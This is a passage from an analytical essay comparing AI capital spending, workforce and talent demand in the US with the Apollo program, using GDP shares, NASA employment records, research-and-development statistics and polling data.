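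In an interview with Brookings on October 8, Van Nieuwerburgh said that the historical figures are measured in different ways and that the railroad share may be too low because it excludes locomotives and the cars they pull. His AI figure, by contrast, includes chips, which are arguably the equivalent of locomotives. He estimates that a typical campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment. If the same proportion holds for the whole projection, the buildings and power supply alone would cost about 1.2% of GDP, around half the railroads' share.

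Mint described the projection as "dwarfing" the railroads, the highways and the internet's infrastructure. Even at face value, the projected 3.63% of GDP is only 1.6 times the railroads' share. The word fits the comparison with Apollo much better, since 3.63% is about sixteen times Apollo's fourteen-year average of 0.23%.

### The case against adjusted figures

Dreier himself calls inflation adjustments a guideline and not a statement of absolute worth. Williamson and Cain, economists who specialize in such conversions, are more skeptical. Their *Defining Measures of Worth* argues that the question of what an old sum is worth today has no clear answer until someone specifies the context. In their example, an accountant earned $2,250 in 1931. Adjusted by the CPI, that is about $40,000 in 2021, when the median accountant earned $77,250. The CPI tracks consumer prices, so it doesn't reflect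 how much pay rose for accountants and everyone else. For comparisons between 1800 and today, they found that different measures can differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

Apollo is also hard to price today because nobody sells Saturn V rockets. NASA's index in effect values the hours people worked in the 1960s at today's pay rates. As NASA explains, the index makes no allowance for productivity gains, but an engineer with modern software may need far fewer hours. The $309 billion is therefore an estimate of what NASA would pay to do the same work again in the same way, and it could probably reach the Moon for less.

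Artemis offers some evidence that NASA's index overstates the price of reaching the Moon. Dreier compares a projected cost of roughly $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, with about $290 billion for Apollo up to Apollo 11, both in inflation-adjusted dollars. The comparison is unfair to Apollo, because Artemis can use launch sites, test stands and a commercial rocket industry that already exist. Artemis also hasn't landed anyone yet, and its cost could still grow, but even twice the projected cost would be well below Apollo's. If NASA's index does overstate the price, it also understates AI's lead over Apollo in dollars.

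Computers pose the opposite problem, because the same money has bought more computing almost every year. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) uses nominal figures and notes that they understate the growth of real investment in computers, because chips and servers have improved. For data-center buildings, nominal figures overstate real growth because construction costs have risen.

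This is a serious objection to using dollars as a measure of computing power, but a weak one to comparing AI's cost with Apollo's, because AI spending in 2026 is already in 2026 dollars and only Apollo's spending has to be converted. Measuring how much more computing the companies bought in 2026 than in 2025 would require adjusting both years for changes in computer prices. Those prices have recently been rising at the second-fastest pace on record, according to Apricitas, and memory prices more than tripled in a year. Some of the growth in AI spending has therefore paid for more expensive parts rather than more machines.

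Adjusting for prices also does not change the fact that Apollo was a purchase made with taxes, while companies' spending on AI is an investment. Stine raised this difference in 2009, when some members of Congress wanted an Apollo-style program for energy. She pointed out that the government was the only customer for Apollo's technology, whereas energy technology has to succeed in a market. AI also has to succeed in a market. The government could not recover the $25.8 billion it spent on Apollo through sales, but Amazon expects to recover what it spends on a data center by renting out the machines. If it is right, its net cost will be zero or less.

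### What a share of GDP does measure

GDP share avoids several of the problems with price indices. It requires no present-day price for a Saturn V and no assumption about how productive engineers have become. It shows how much of the economy's output, at the prices of the time, went to one purpose. Officer and Williamson describe it as a measure of how important something is to society. That is close to what people mean when they ask whether AI is "bigger than Apollo" as a national priority.

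A share of GDP doesn't measure sacrifice. Officer and Williamson observe that the money a very poor person needs for a week of macaroni and cheese might be a wealthy person's tip to a doorman. The same holds for countries. Americans produce far more per person than they did in 1966, so giving up 2% of GDP now leaves them with much more than it would have then. Comparing shares of GDP therefore overstates AI's burden on the country relative to Apollo's.

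Imports also complicate the idea of commitment, because most of the computers going into American data centers come from abroad. Apricitas puts imports of computers and their parts at nearly $400 billion a year. An American company that buys a server made in Taiwan commits its own money, but the work that went into the server was largely Taiwanese. Apollo's money went mainly to American contractors and civil servants. The share of national income committed to AI is several times larger than Apollo's was, but AI's lead must be smaller when measured as a share of the nation's own workers and factories.

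Some readers may also object to the word "commitment", because no one chose to devote 2% of GDP to AI. Congress voted for Apollo every year and could have stopped it, while the AI total is the sum of separate choices by competing companies. This is a good reason not to treat the share as a sign of national resolve. But since a server costs the same whether Congress or Amazon pays for it, the share still measures the size of the effort.

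The most useful conversion therefore depends on what someone wants to know about Apollo:

| Question | Measure | Apollo's whole cost today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the government have bought of everything the economy produces? | GDP price index | about 190 |
| How much household shopping did taxpayers give up? | CPI | about 250 |
| What would NASA pay to repeat the same work? | New Start Index | 309 |
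| What would take as large a part of the economy? | Share of GDP | about 1,000 |

The last row is the best starting point for judging the size of the AI effort, provided that the comparison uses single years and American spending on both sides. On that basis, AI capital expenditure is between three and four times Apollo's spending at its peak. The ratio would be lower without the companies' ordinary cloud and retail businesses, which are hard to separate out, and higher if the accounts captured all the smaller builders and leased data centers.

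The table does not measure how much technical progress the money bought. Most of Apollo's money paid people who spent years designing and testing machines that had not existed before. About two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is for computing equipment that suppliers already know how to make. Two programs with the same share of GDP could therefore have very different numbers of people working on unsolved problems.

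## Employment counts: Apollo's 400,000 workers and AI's computers

The 400,000 workers usually credited to Apollo were all the people working for NASA in mid-1965, on all projects. Probably about 250,000 of them worked on Apollo. AI spending supports far fewer workers per dollar, although comparing rocket engineers with computer chips exaggerates the gap.

### Where the number comes from

The best employment record is in the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), a statistical history that NASA commissioned from the Library of Congress. It gives the number of people working for the agency on June 30 of each year. The last column below is each year's total multiplied by the share assigned to crewed spaceflight in the book, which is available only from 1964.

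| June 30 | NASA staff | Contractor staff | Total | Crewed spaceflight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 46,700 | – |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 75,000 | – |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 139,200 | – |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 248,300 | – |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 379,600 | 262,000 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 411,000 | 285,000 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 396,000 | 274,000 |
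| 1967 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 309,100 | 202,000 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 246,200 | 164,000 |

The contractor numbers are approximate. The law required NASA to report its own staff accurately, but the agency had no regular digest of contractor employment until January 1965, so the earlier counts are presumably reconstructions.

The employment counts also include people who didn't work directly on spacecraft. In 1965, about 254,000 of the 411,000 workers counted were employed by contractors and subcontractors on research and development. Another 85,000 made materials and supplies. A comparable count for AI would include the people who make cable, steel and cooling equipment.

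When ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website, asked about the 400,000 figure, a NASA spokesperson cited 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors in the mid-1960s. The contractor figure is the rounded 1965 count. The federal figure matches the number of permanent civil-service positions in NASA's budget for the end of fiscal 1965, which excludes temporary staff and officers on loan from the armed forces.

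NASA's illustrated history of the program, *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (reproduced by Apollo Explorer), lists 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities, for a higher total of 433,000. Its figures are rounded and have no exact date, so the *Data Book* is the safer source.

Accounts also disagree about the peak year. *American Space Programme Diminishes*, a newspaper report of April 1968, puts the peak in 1966, at 420,000 workers. The June counts are highest in 1965, but employment could have been slightly higher at some point in the following winter. NASA's civil service kept growing until 1967, which may have added to the confusion.

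### How many of them worked on Apollo

Andrews (2016), in *10 Things You May Not Know About the Apollo Program*, says that some 34,000 NASA employees and 375,000 contractors took part in the Moon program, but those figures cover the whole agency's workforce. NASA has encouraged this mistake with a page that attributes 400,000 workers to the crewed spaceflight program alone. An Apollo-era NASA fact sheet lists more than 350,000 people at industrial firms making equipment for Apollo and its Saturn rockets. That figure is so close to the 370,000 people in industry who were working for the whole agency in 1965 that it is probably also an agency-wide count.

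A better estimate of Apollo's peak workforce is around 250,000, which fits three figures reasonably well. Crewed spaceflight accounted for 285,000 people in 1965, but that includes Project Gemini. Van Nimmen and colleagues also write that the lunar landing was never more than 60% of NASA's effort, which would mean at most 247,000 people. Apollo's $3.3 billion was 56% of NASA's spending in fiscal 1966, so if workers were spread in the same proportion as money, about 227,000 worked on Apollo.

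NASA's own staff were less focused on Apollo than its contractors were. Of the 33,200 permanent positions in the 1965 budget, 9,369 were assigned directly to Apollo. Another 10,900 were administrative and support jobs that served every program.

Curiously, 400,000 could still be about right as an answer to a different question, which is how many people *ever* worked on Apollo. All these counts are for a single day. At the launch site in Florida, annual turnover among contractors ranged from 14% to 25%, according to *Moonport*. If a workforce of 250,000 replaced 14% of its members every year, 425,000 people would have passed through it in five years. (Some of those who left one contractor surely went to work on Apollo for another, so the true number would be lower for any given rate.)

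### How quickly the jobs went

By 1969, the year of the first landing, NASA's workforce had fallen by 190,000, or 44%, from its peak, according to Apollo Explorer. By 1974, 126,000 people remained.

The evidence for Apollo alone is a remark by Albert Siepert, a deputy director of the Kennedy Space Center. *Moonport* recounts that in February 1969 he told visiting congressmen that Apollo employment had risen rapidly to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 in 18 months. Both employment figures are plausible, but the June counts show a slower fall. Crewed spaceflight still had 274,000 workers in mid-1966 and 202,000 a year later, so the whole decline must have taken closer to three years.

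Siepert said the center had used contractors because hiring everyone into the government for such a short buildup would have disrupted the civil service. The aerospace industry was also ready to do the work. It had 1,253,000 employees in 1963, or 7.4% of all American manufacturing employees, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures* (1964).

Employment at the launch site peaked later, at 26,000 in 1968, because its crews had the most to do after the factories had delivered. It fell to 16,235 by mid-1970. The space program had provided more than 40% of the jobs in the surrounding county, and reporters described long lines at the employment office. *Moonport* argues that the reporters exaggerated, since local unemployment never exceeded 6.5% and contractors moved many of their workers elsewhere.

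### Apollo's share of the workforce

About 71 million American civilians had jobs in 1965, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a little over 160 million do now. NASA's 411,000 workers were 0.58% of the 1965 total, and Apollo's 250,000 were 0.35%. The same shares today would be about 940,000 and 570,000 people.

Kraemer, in *Organizing for Exploration*, describes Apollo as a mobilization comparable in relative scale to the one for the Second World War. The comparison can't be right for the number of people, because the armed forces alone had about 12 million members at the end of that war. It makes more sense for speed, because NASA's contractor workforce grew tenfold between 1960 and 1965.

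### How much of Apollo's money became wages

NASA spent $5.93 billion in fiscal 1966, when its workforce averaged about 403,500. That is $14,700 per worker, or roughly $185,000 in today's prices using NASA's index.

*Aerospace Facts and Figures 1967* (Aerospace Industries Association, 1967) reports that aerospace companies paid $11.2 billion to about 1,298,000 employees in 1966, an average of $8,600 each. If everyone in NASA's count earned that much, wages would have made up 59% of the agency's spending. The real share could be higher, since NASA's programs employed many engineers, or lower, since the count includes people at ordinary suppliers.

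The same source gives a lower figure using a different method. Payrolls came to 46.4% of aerospace companies' sales. This excludes wages paid by suppliers in other industries, which are included in the price aerospace companies pay for materials such as metal or wire.

The two percentages imply that between $12 billion and $15 billion of Apollo's $25.8 billion went to wages. The other $11 billion to $14 billion covered materials, parts, machinery, taxes and profits. The materials included those for Apollo's buildings, which cost only $1.8 billion in total. After-tax profits were only 3.0% of aerospace sales.

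Some of the work was labor-intensive. According to ClearanceJobs, seamstresses at a company related to the maker of Playtex bras sewed each spacesuit by hand, and a stitch misplaced by 1/32 of an inch could cause a suit to be rejected.

### Who works on AI

No agency publishes a count of AI workers like NASA's, so the numbers below are rough estimates.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employed thousands of people in late 2025. Even if the five leading laboratories now averaged 10,000 employees, a generous assumption, their combined staff would be a fifth of Apollo's workforce in 1965. The laboratories also spend more on computing than on staff. Computing accounted for just over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

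Construction employs more people. The American construction industry has roughly $2 trillion in annual revenue and about 8 million employees, or one for every $250,000 in revenue. At that rate, the $42 billion a year that Apricitas reports for data-center construction would support about 170,000 workers. The number on building sites may be lower, because data centers contain an unusual amount of expensive machinery.

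Chip companies have few employees relative to their revenue. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had $130.5 billion of revenue and about 36,000 employees in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to its annual report. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures those chips, reported about $90 billion of revenue for 2024 and more than 80,000 employees.

| Organization or industry | Year | Spending or sales per worker | In roughly today's prices |
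|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, with its contractors and suppliers | fiscal 1966 | $14,700 | $185,000 |
| US aerospace industry | 1966 | $18,600 | $235,000 |
| US construction industry | mid-2020s | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| TSMC | 2024 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Nvidia | fiscal 2025 | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |

Nvidia's figure isn't comparable with NASA's, though it looks about twenty times as large. NASA's count includes its suppliers' workers, but Nvidia's headcount excludes the people who make its products, because Nvidia owns no chip factories.

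### The contrast, supplier by supplier

It is fairer to trace the spending on a whole data center, such as Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus. AI chips are the largest part of its $5.6 billion of computing equipment, which also includes memory, networking and servers.

Every $1 million of Nvidia's sales requires about 0.28 worker-years at Nvidia and about $250,000 in manufacturing and other production costs. If all of that $250,000 went to TSMC, it would pay for another 0.23 worker-years. Doubling the total to allow for memory makers, server assemblers and their suppliers gives about one worker-year per $1 million. At that rate, the $5.6 billion of equipment would take 5,600 worker-years. The remaining $2.6 billion, for the building and its power supply, would take about 10,400 worker-years at the construction industry's rate.

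On these assumptions, the campus takes 16,000 worker-years, or about $510,000 per worker-year. Apollo cost $185,000 per worker-year in today's prices, so the same money would have employed nearly three times as many people on Apollo.

Part of that difference comes from higher productivity across the whole economy rather than from chips. GDP per worker was about $10,800 in 1966 and is now about $200,000. NASA's spending per worker was 1.4 times GDP per worker in 1966, and the campus's is about 2.6 times GDP per worker today. Relative to the economy of its time, AI is therefore about half as labor-intensive as Apollo.

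The doubling for suppliers is the weakest step in this estimate. If the equipment took two worker-years per $1 million, the cost per worker-year would fall to about $380,000, still around twice Apollo's. It would take an implausibly large number of uncounted suppliers to match Apollo's figure.

The building accounts for less than a third of the campus's cost but, on these estimates, about two thirds of the work. Spending on chips also pays for labor, but 62% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, or $81.5 billion, was operating profit. Production costs took 25%, and the other 13% went to research and administration, much of it for salaries. Many of the production workers are abroad, so a count of American jobs would miss them.

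### Dollars, worker-years or things built

Physical output is the least useful measure for comparing Apollo with AI because the two efforts' outputs have no common unit. Apollo produced rockets, spacecraft and six Moon landings, and AI companies produce computing capacity and the models they train with it. Physical measures are better for comparing one year of AI with another.

Apollo and AI can be compared in worker-years, and AI looks much smaller by that measure than by spending. The estimated 170,000 builders are 0.1% of American employment. If 70% of the four largest companies' capital expenditure were spent in the United States, all of it on campuses like Van Nieuwerburgh's, buildings and power supplies would need about 650,000 workers (0.4% of employment), including some who make the machinery. That figure is certainly too high, since the companies also buy warehouses and delivery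 equipment. Laboratory staff and American chip designers would add a little to either estimate. Apollo's share was 0.35%, so AI may well use no more of the country's labor than Apollo did, even though its spending is three to four times as large a share of GDP.

Worker-years are an imperfect measure of effort because they count an hour of a security guard's work the same as an hour of a chip designer's. They also ignore the tools people use, so a program that replaced a thousand draftsmen with software would appear to involve less effort, even if it got more done.

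Dollars reflect both skill and equipment, so they are the best of the three measures of overall size, but they also include suppliers' profits, which were negligible for Apollo and are very large for AI. If all the equipment on a data center campus carried Nvidia's profit margin, about 42% of the campus's cost would be profit. Subtracting that profit would cut American AI spending, as a share of GDP, from 3.7 times Apollo's 1966 level to about 2.1 times. The real reduction should be smaller, because Google designs many of its own AI chips and server assemblers earn much thinner margins than Nvidia.

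## Surveys of scientists and engineers: the claim on scarce talent

At NASA's height in the mid-1960s, nearly 6% of American scientists and engineers worked on its projects, and probably a little over half of that group worked on Apollo. NASA's share of people doing research and development was as high as a fifth. The leading AI laboratories employ less than 1% of today's scientists and engineers, but companies hire most of the people who earn doctorates in AI.

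### How many NASA used

In the 1960s, "scientist" or "engineer" usually meant someone whose work in the field required a college degree or the equivalent. By that definition, the United States had about 500,000 scientists and 950,000 engineers in 1963, according to *Needs and Resources*, a 1964 National Academies committee report that used National Science Foundation data. The committee counted 250,000 school teachers of science and mathematics separately.

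NASA put the number of scientists and engineers in the United States at 1.42 million. On January 1, 1963, about 42,000 of them, or 3%, were working on NASA projects. NASA itself employed about 9,300 of these, and the others worked for companies, universities and other government agencies.

NASA expected to need 97,000 scientists and engineers by 1965, slightly more than 6% of the projected total. It assumed that each dollar of contracts would keep requiring as many of them as before, which can overstate the need. In 1962 aerospace companies added fewer scientists and engineers for NASA's work than the agency's spending had implied, because they reassigned and retrained existing employees. One company found 12% of the new engineers it needed among its own workers.

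The employment counts provide a rough check. NASA's whole workforce, including contractors, about doubled between January 1963 and January 1965. If scientists and engineers remained the same share of that workforce, they numbered about 86,000 by January 1965, or 5.5% of the national total. If Apollo used technical staff in proportion to its 56% share of NASA's spending, it had between 48,000 and 54,000 scientists and engineers, or 3% to 3.5% of the national total.

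These shares are much larger among people who developed new technology, because three out of five engineers in 1963 did other work, such as running factories. The National Science Foundation counted about 495,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1965, with part-time researchers counted as fractions. If everyone in NASA's total did research and development, the agency had 17% to 20% of these people and Apollo had 10% or 11%. These are upper limits, because some of NASA's engineers supervised production or ran launch sites. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2002) lists space as 21% of the country's research and development spending in 1965, which fits these estimates fairly well.

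NASA's share of *additional* scientists and engineers was larger still. The agency expected the national total to reach 1.925 million by January 1970, an average gain of 72,000 a year. It expected to add 55,000 people in two years, 38% of the national gain over that time (or about 30%, using the lower estimate of 86,000). A dean trying to hire an engineer in 1964 could reasonably have felt that NASA was taking far more than 6% of the candidates.

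### The dispute of 1963 and 1964

On April 19, 1963, Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, wrote that Apollo did not deserve its priority within the space program. He thought uncrewed probes could collect more and better data at about 1% of the cost. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions, describes the debate that followed in the press. One of the main charges was that the space program lured promising young people away from other worthwhile research.

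Abelson also conducted an informal survey and found scientists overwhelmingly against the crewed landing, according to *Moonport*. He warned that if the project turned out to have no military, scientific or economic value, the country would have "put in a lot of engineering talent and research" for nothing. An informal survey by a prominent opponent isn't strong evidence of what scientists thought. The Senate's space committee heard a wider range of opinion from ten scientists, including Abelson, whom it invited to testify that June. The witnesses came closest to agreeing that the deadline probably encouraged waste and that many national problems deserved equal attention. They did not agree that the emphasis on space was distorting American science.

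The strongest protest came from Warren Weaver, vice-president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. He thought Apollo would cost more than $30 billion and wrote a list of other things that sum would buy. One was seven-year scholarships, at $4,000 a year, for 50,000 new scientists and engineers to earn doctorates. The scholarships would have cost $1.4 billion, less than 5% of his total. Weaver was arguing against Apollo, but his figures also suggest that the shortage of talent was partly a choice. The country could have paid for both Apollo and the scholarships by spending slightly more, although the new researchers would have finished training too late to help with Apollo.

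The sociologist Amitai Etzioni took up the complaint in his 1964 book *The Moon-Doggle*. According to a contemporary Kirkus review, he rejected the defense of the space program as public works because it drained professional science while unskilled people stayed unemployed. James Webb, NASA's administrator, had a partial answer on unemployment. Gisler and Sornette recount that he told President Johnson in 1965 that NASA had spent $331 million the year before in 120 cities with high unemployment. But that money didn't necessarily go to unemployed people, and a factory making guidance equipment needed few unskilled workers.

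Decades later, Etzioni (2008) admitted in *Obama's space* that the book was polemical but maintained that history had supported its argument that near space would bring more benefits than deeper space. That argument is separate from the claim about the drain on talent.

NASA answered the charge about scarce talent with staffing figures. Of the roughly 3,700 scientists and engineers it recruited between July 1961 and September 1962, only 30 had been professors teaching at universities. About 3,000 (in full-time equivalents) of the 42,000 people on its projects were university faculty and graduate assistants, and NASA pointed out that the faculty kept teaching while they did its research.

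The agency also paid to train new researchers. It began in 1962 with grants for 100 graduate students at ten universities, and another $15 million in 1963 raised the number to 886 students at 88 universities. Eventually it planned to support about 4,000 students at a time, which would yield about 1,000 new doctorates a year.

The figure of 30 professors addresses only part of the complaint because it covers only NASA's own hiring, and more than three quarters of the scientists and engineers worked for contractors and other outside employers. It also leaves out new graduates, whom critics worried about most. ERE (2019), a trade publication for recruiters, quotes an engineer who drove to Cape Canaveral with a friend before either had graduated. Within a week, both had telegrams offering jobs at $7,729 a year. NASA and its contractors hired many others without meeting them, based on their grades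 and field of study.

The training grants could not have replaced these people in time. A student who began a three-year grant in 1963 would have finished in 1966, after NASA's workforce had started to shrink. Most jobs on Apollo also didn't require a doctorate, so the grants helped universities more than industry.

### Whether other research suffered

Spending records are some of the best evidence on this. The table uses the U.S. Census Bureau's figures for all public and private American research and development.

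| Year | Total ($ billion) | Defense | Space | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 13.7 | 53% | 3% | 44% |
| 1962 | 15.6 | 49% | 7% | 45% |
| 1963 | 17.5 | 42% | 14% | 43% |
| 1964 | 19.1 | 37% | 19% | 43% |
| 1965 | 20.3 | 33% | 21% | 45% |

Almost all of the share that space gained came from defense. Research for other purposes, including medicine and most commercial products, kept a nearly constant share of a growing total. Spending on this research rose from about $6.0 billion to $9.1 billion in five years, without adjusting for inflation, while spending on defense research fell from about $7.3 billion to $6.7 billion. Civilian research therefore did not shrink to make room for the Moon, contrary to the simplest version of the critics' claim.

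Defense also employed far more scientists and engineers than NASA. The government published no figures on how many worked for each purpose, so the committee behind *Needs and Resources* sponsored an estimate by William Nordhaus and Wilbert Annis. They found that 20% to 30% of scientists, engineers and science teachers worked on national security, a category that included space. That is 340,000 to 510,000 people, of whom NASA's 42,000 were roughly a tenth. Without Apollo, many rocket engineers would probably have built missiles, and few would have done medical research, which needed different training.

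However, research budgets can grow without buying much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, the pay of American scientists and engineers rose significantly when the government spent more on research, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. It takes years to train more of them, so part of any increase in spending goes into higher salaries. Companies with no government contracts have to match those salaries, so their own research budgets pay for fewer researchers.

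Apollo could have crowded out other research by that mechanism without anyone leaving a civilian laboratory. Goolsbee's data begin after Apollo's peak, so they don't show how large the effect was in 1965. Together with the spending figures, the data support a moderate version of the complaint. Apollo probably made engineers more expensive and harder to find, but civilian research kept growing.

### Counting AI researchers

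There is no standard definition of an AI researcher, and good numbers are scarce across the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact among the systems struggling to keep up with the technology.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 37,000 computer and information research scientists in the United States in 2023. These jobs typically require at least a master's degree. The category is a fairly close match for AI researchers, but it includes people who study other parts of computing and leaves out many of the engineers who train AI models.

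The *Global AI Talent Report* of 2019 counted about 22,400 people worldwide who had published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. The number must be far higher now, because NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received fewer than 5,000 papers in 2018 and more than 21,000 in 2025. But author counts include students who will never work on a large model, and omit people whose employers keep their results secret.

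A third possibility is to count the staff of the leading laboratories. The generous assumption used earlier, 10,000 employees at each of five laboratories, gives 50,000 people. About 9 million Americans work in computing, mathematics, engineering and science, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 50,000 would be less than 0.6% of that workforce even if they were all scientists or engineers in the United States, and not all of them are.

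AI companies make a much larger claim on new specialists. In 2011, 41% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to industry and 42% to universities. By 2022, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, 71% went to industry and 20% to universities. "Industry" covers any company, so these people didn't all join frontier laboratories. Universities may also have kept hiring similar numbers if the total number of graduates was growing. Even so, a shift of that size in eleven years, most of it before the current spending boom, is hard to explain without strong competition from companies.

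Pay is another sign of scarcity, at least at the top. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that very few people had received anything like that. The median American computer research scientist earned about $145,000 in 2023. The salary in the telegrams that ERE describes was $7,729, less than the $8,600 that the average aerospace employee earned in 1966. NASA was short of engineers in general and could hire beginners at government rates. The AI companies are bidding for the few people with experience of training the largest models, which no university course can supply quickly.

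There is also direct evidence of displacement. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. These departures removed teachers, which is closer to what Etzioni and Abelson feared than anything in NASA's figures. NASA had recruited only 30 professors in fifteen months. But the study looked at startups in AI itself, so it doesn't establish that medicine or physics lost researchers.

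### Two shares of the workforce

The comparison between the space program and AI reverses depending on which workforce is the denominator.

| Group | NASA in the mid-1960s | Apollo's part | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US scientists and engineers | 5.5–6% | 3–3.5% | Under 0.6% (staff of five laboratories) |
| Research staff | At most 17–20% of all research and development | At most 10–11% | 27% of computer research scientists, if the five laboratories have 10,000 researchers |
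| New scientists and engineers | 30–38% of the national gain | – | 71% of new AI doctorates (all companies) |

The 27% is only an illustration, because the laboratories don't publish comparable counts of researchers. The table also compares a government agency that drew on every technical field with companies that draw mainly on one. If the AI share were measured against all American research staff, as the NASA share is, it would be a small fraction of 27%.

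A wider definition of the AI effort would raise the first row. To match Apollo's share of all scientists and engineers, AI would need between 270,000 and 320,000 of them in the United States. Chip designers, data-center engineers and the cloud companies' AI teams might conceivably add up to that many. But a much wider definition would include programmers who add chatbots to company websites, who use AI rather than develop it.

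The broad measure is reasonable for Apollo, because the work divided into thousands of tasks that a competent engineer could learn. For AI, whether it is reasonable depends on the question. Five laboratories don't take up a large part of the supply of programmers available to a hospital, but a university hiring a professor of machine learning competes with nearly every technology company.

### Computing in place of researchers

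Apollo's engineers used computers for calculation, but more computing in the 1960s would not have designed a rocket engine. AI companies can replace some research labor with computing. They can have machines test hundreds of versions of a method, so researchers don't have to work out beforehand which will succeed. They can also use existing models to write code and run experiments for new ones.

The substitution has limits because researchers also need computing. If a laboratory doubles its staff without buying more chips, each researcher has half as much computing for experiments.

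AI systems have taken over much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a system gets a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis and confirm the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or over 90%, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Both reports say the bottleneck is now code review, which people still have to do.

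Code is only part of research, and reproducing a paper is easier than choosing a good research question. In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so the number needs an outside check. The company has an interest in appearing to be ahead, although it also reported that the pace of its AI development had not doubled in a sustained way.

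The two findings are compatible. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that both news reports mention, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that Claude's 26% once took 26% of the staff's time and that Claude now does it instantly. Then *p* is 0.26, *p*/*s* is zero, and the whole process is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work in no time at all.

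The formula simplifies real research. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which should increase the gain, but people have to supervise the work Claude leads, and experiments take as long to run as before. Whether a faster pace would bring AGI forward depends on how progress responds to research effort, which is a question for the models that estimate AGI dates from spending and computing power.

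Headcount is therefore a poorer measure of effort for AI than it was for Apollo. NASA's staff numbers rose and fell roughly with the amount of work it was doing, but an AI laboratory can increase its research effort by renting more chips without hiring anyone. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, summarized by The Decoder, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Its headcount would then understate its effort by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

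The correction needed in 2026 is far smaller. If Claude's 26% replaced work that people would otherwise have done, a laboratory with 10,000 researchers would be doing the work of about 13,500. Even with that increase, the AI laboratories' share of all scientists and engineers would be far below Apollo's. Adding the 3,500 additional researchers to the laboratory's spending on computing would count their work twice, because that spending already includes the chips that do it.

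## Polls, votes and balance sheets: could either effort be sustained?

Congress paid for the Moon program even though only one poll in the Apollo years found that a majority of Americans thought it was worth the cost, according to *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003), a review of the polling by a historian at the Smithsonian's air and space museum. In that poll, taken when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, 53% thought so.

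AI companies need shareholders, lenders and customers to keep paying, but they don't need the support of a majority of voters. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in, and Amazon had done so over the previous twelve months.

### What the polls asked

According to Launius, one of the main poll questions was "Would you favor or oppose US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon?" He has results for June 1961, February and October 1965, July 1967 and April 1970. The October 1965 poll was the only one in which more than half of respondents were in favor.

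Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans said the government was spending too much on space, but fewer wanted to cut the space budget. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to reduce it and 16% wanted to increase it. Over the next three and a half years, support for a cut rose to 40% and support for an increase fell to 14%.

Public support looks much stronger in polls from 1964. Gisler and Sornette cite surveys from that year in which 64% to 69% of the public favored landing an American on the Moon and 78% wanted Apollo to continue at the same pace or faster. In their summary, neither question mentioned government spending. Launius warns that answers about funding are extremely sensitive to wording, and that Americans often support a program in principle but oppose paying for it.

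The New Atlantis adds that pollsters in the 1960s conducted surveys irregularly and changed the wording from one to the next, which makes trends hard to trace. It still concludes that in most of the available polls a plurality, and sometimes a majority, opposed the space program. In a Harris survey of April 1970, a majority was still opposed in retrospect. Support may have fallen in the nine months after the landing, or the Harris question may have been worded less favorably to the program.

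Space also did badly when people had to rank it against other uses of public money. A poll in six cities found that residents would rather spend on five other things, including pollution, poverty and job training. (Launius's text dates the *New York Times* report of this poll to the end of 1965, but his footnote cites the paper of December 3, 1967, and Gisler and Sornette also give 1967.)

Some of these answers may reflect an overestimate of NASA's budget. In 1997, the average American thought NASA received 20% of federal spending, when the true share was below 1%. Launius gives no such figure for the 1960s. If people overestimated the budget then too, some of those who called it too high would have been objecting to more than NASA actually received.

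### From the vote of 1961 to the last budget

Unlike the public, Congress did not hesitate at first. By July 20, 1961, it had authorized a space budget 60% larger than the one President Eisenhower had requested that January. Gisler and Sornette, quoting *Fortune*, say there was hardly a dissenting vote.

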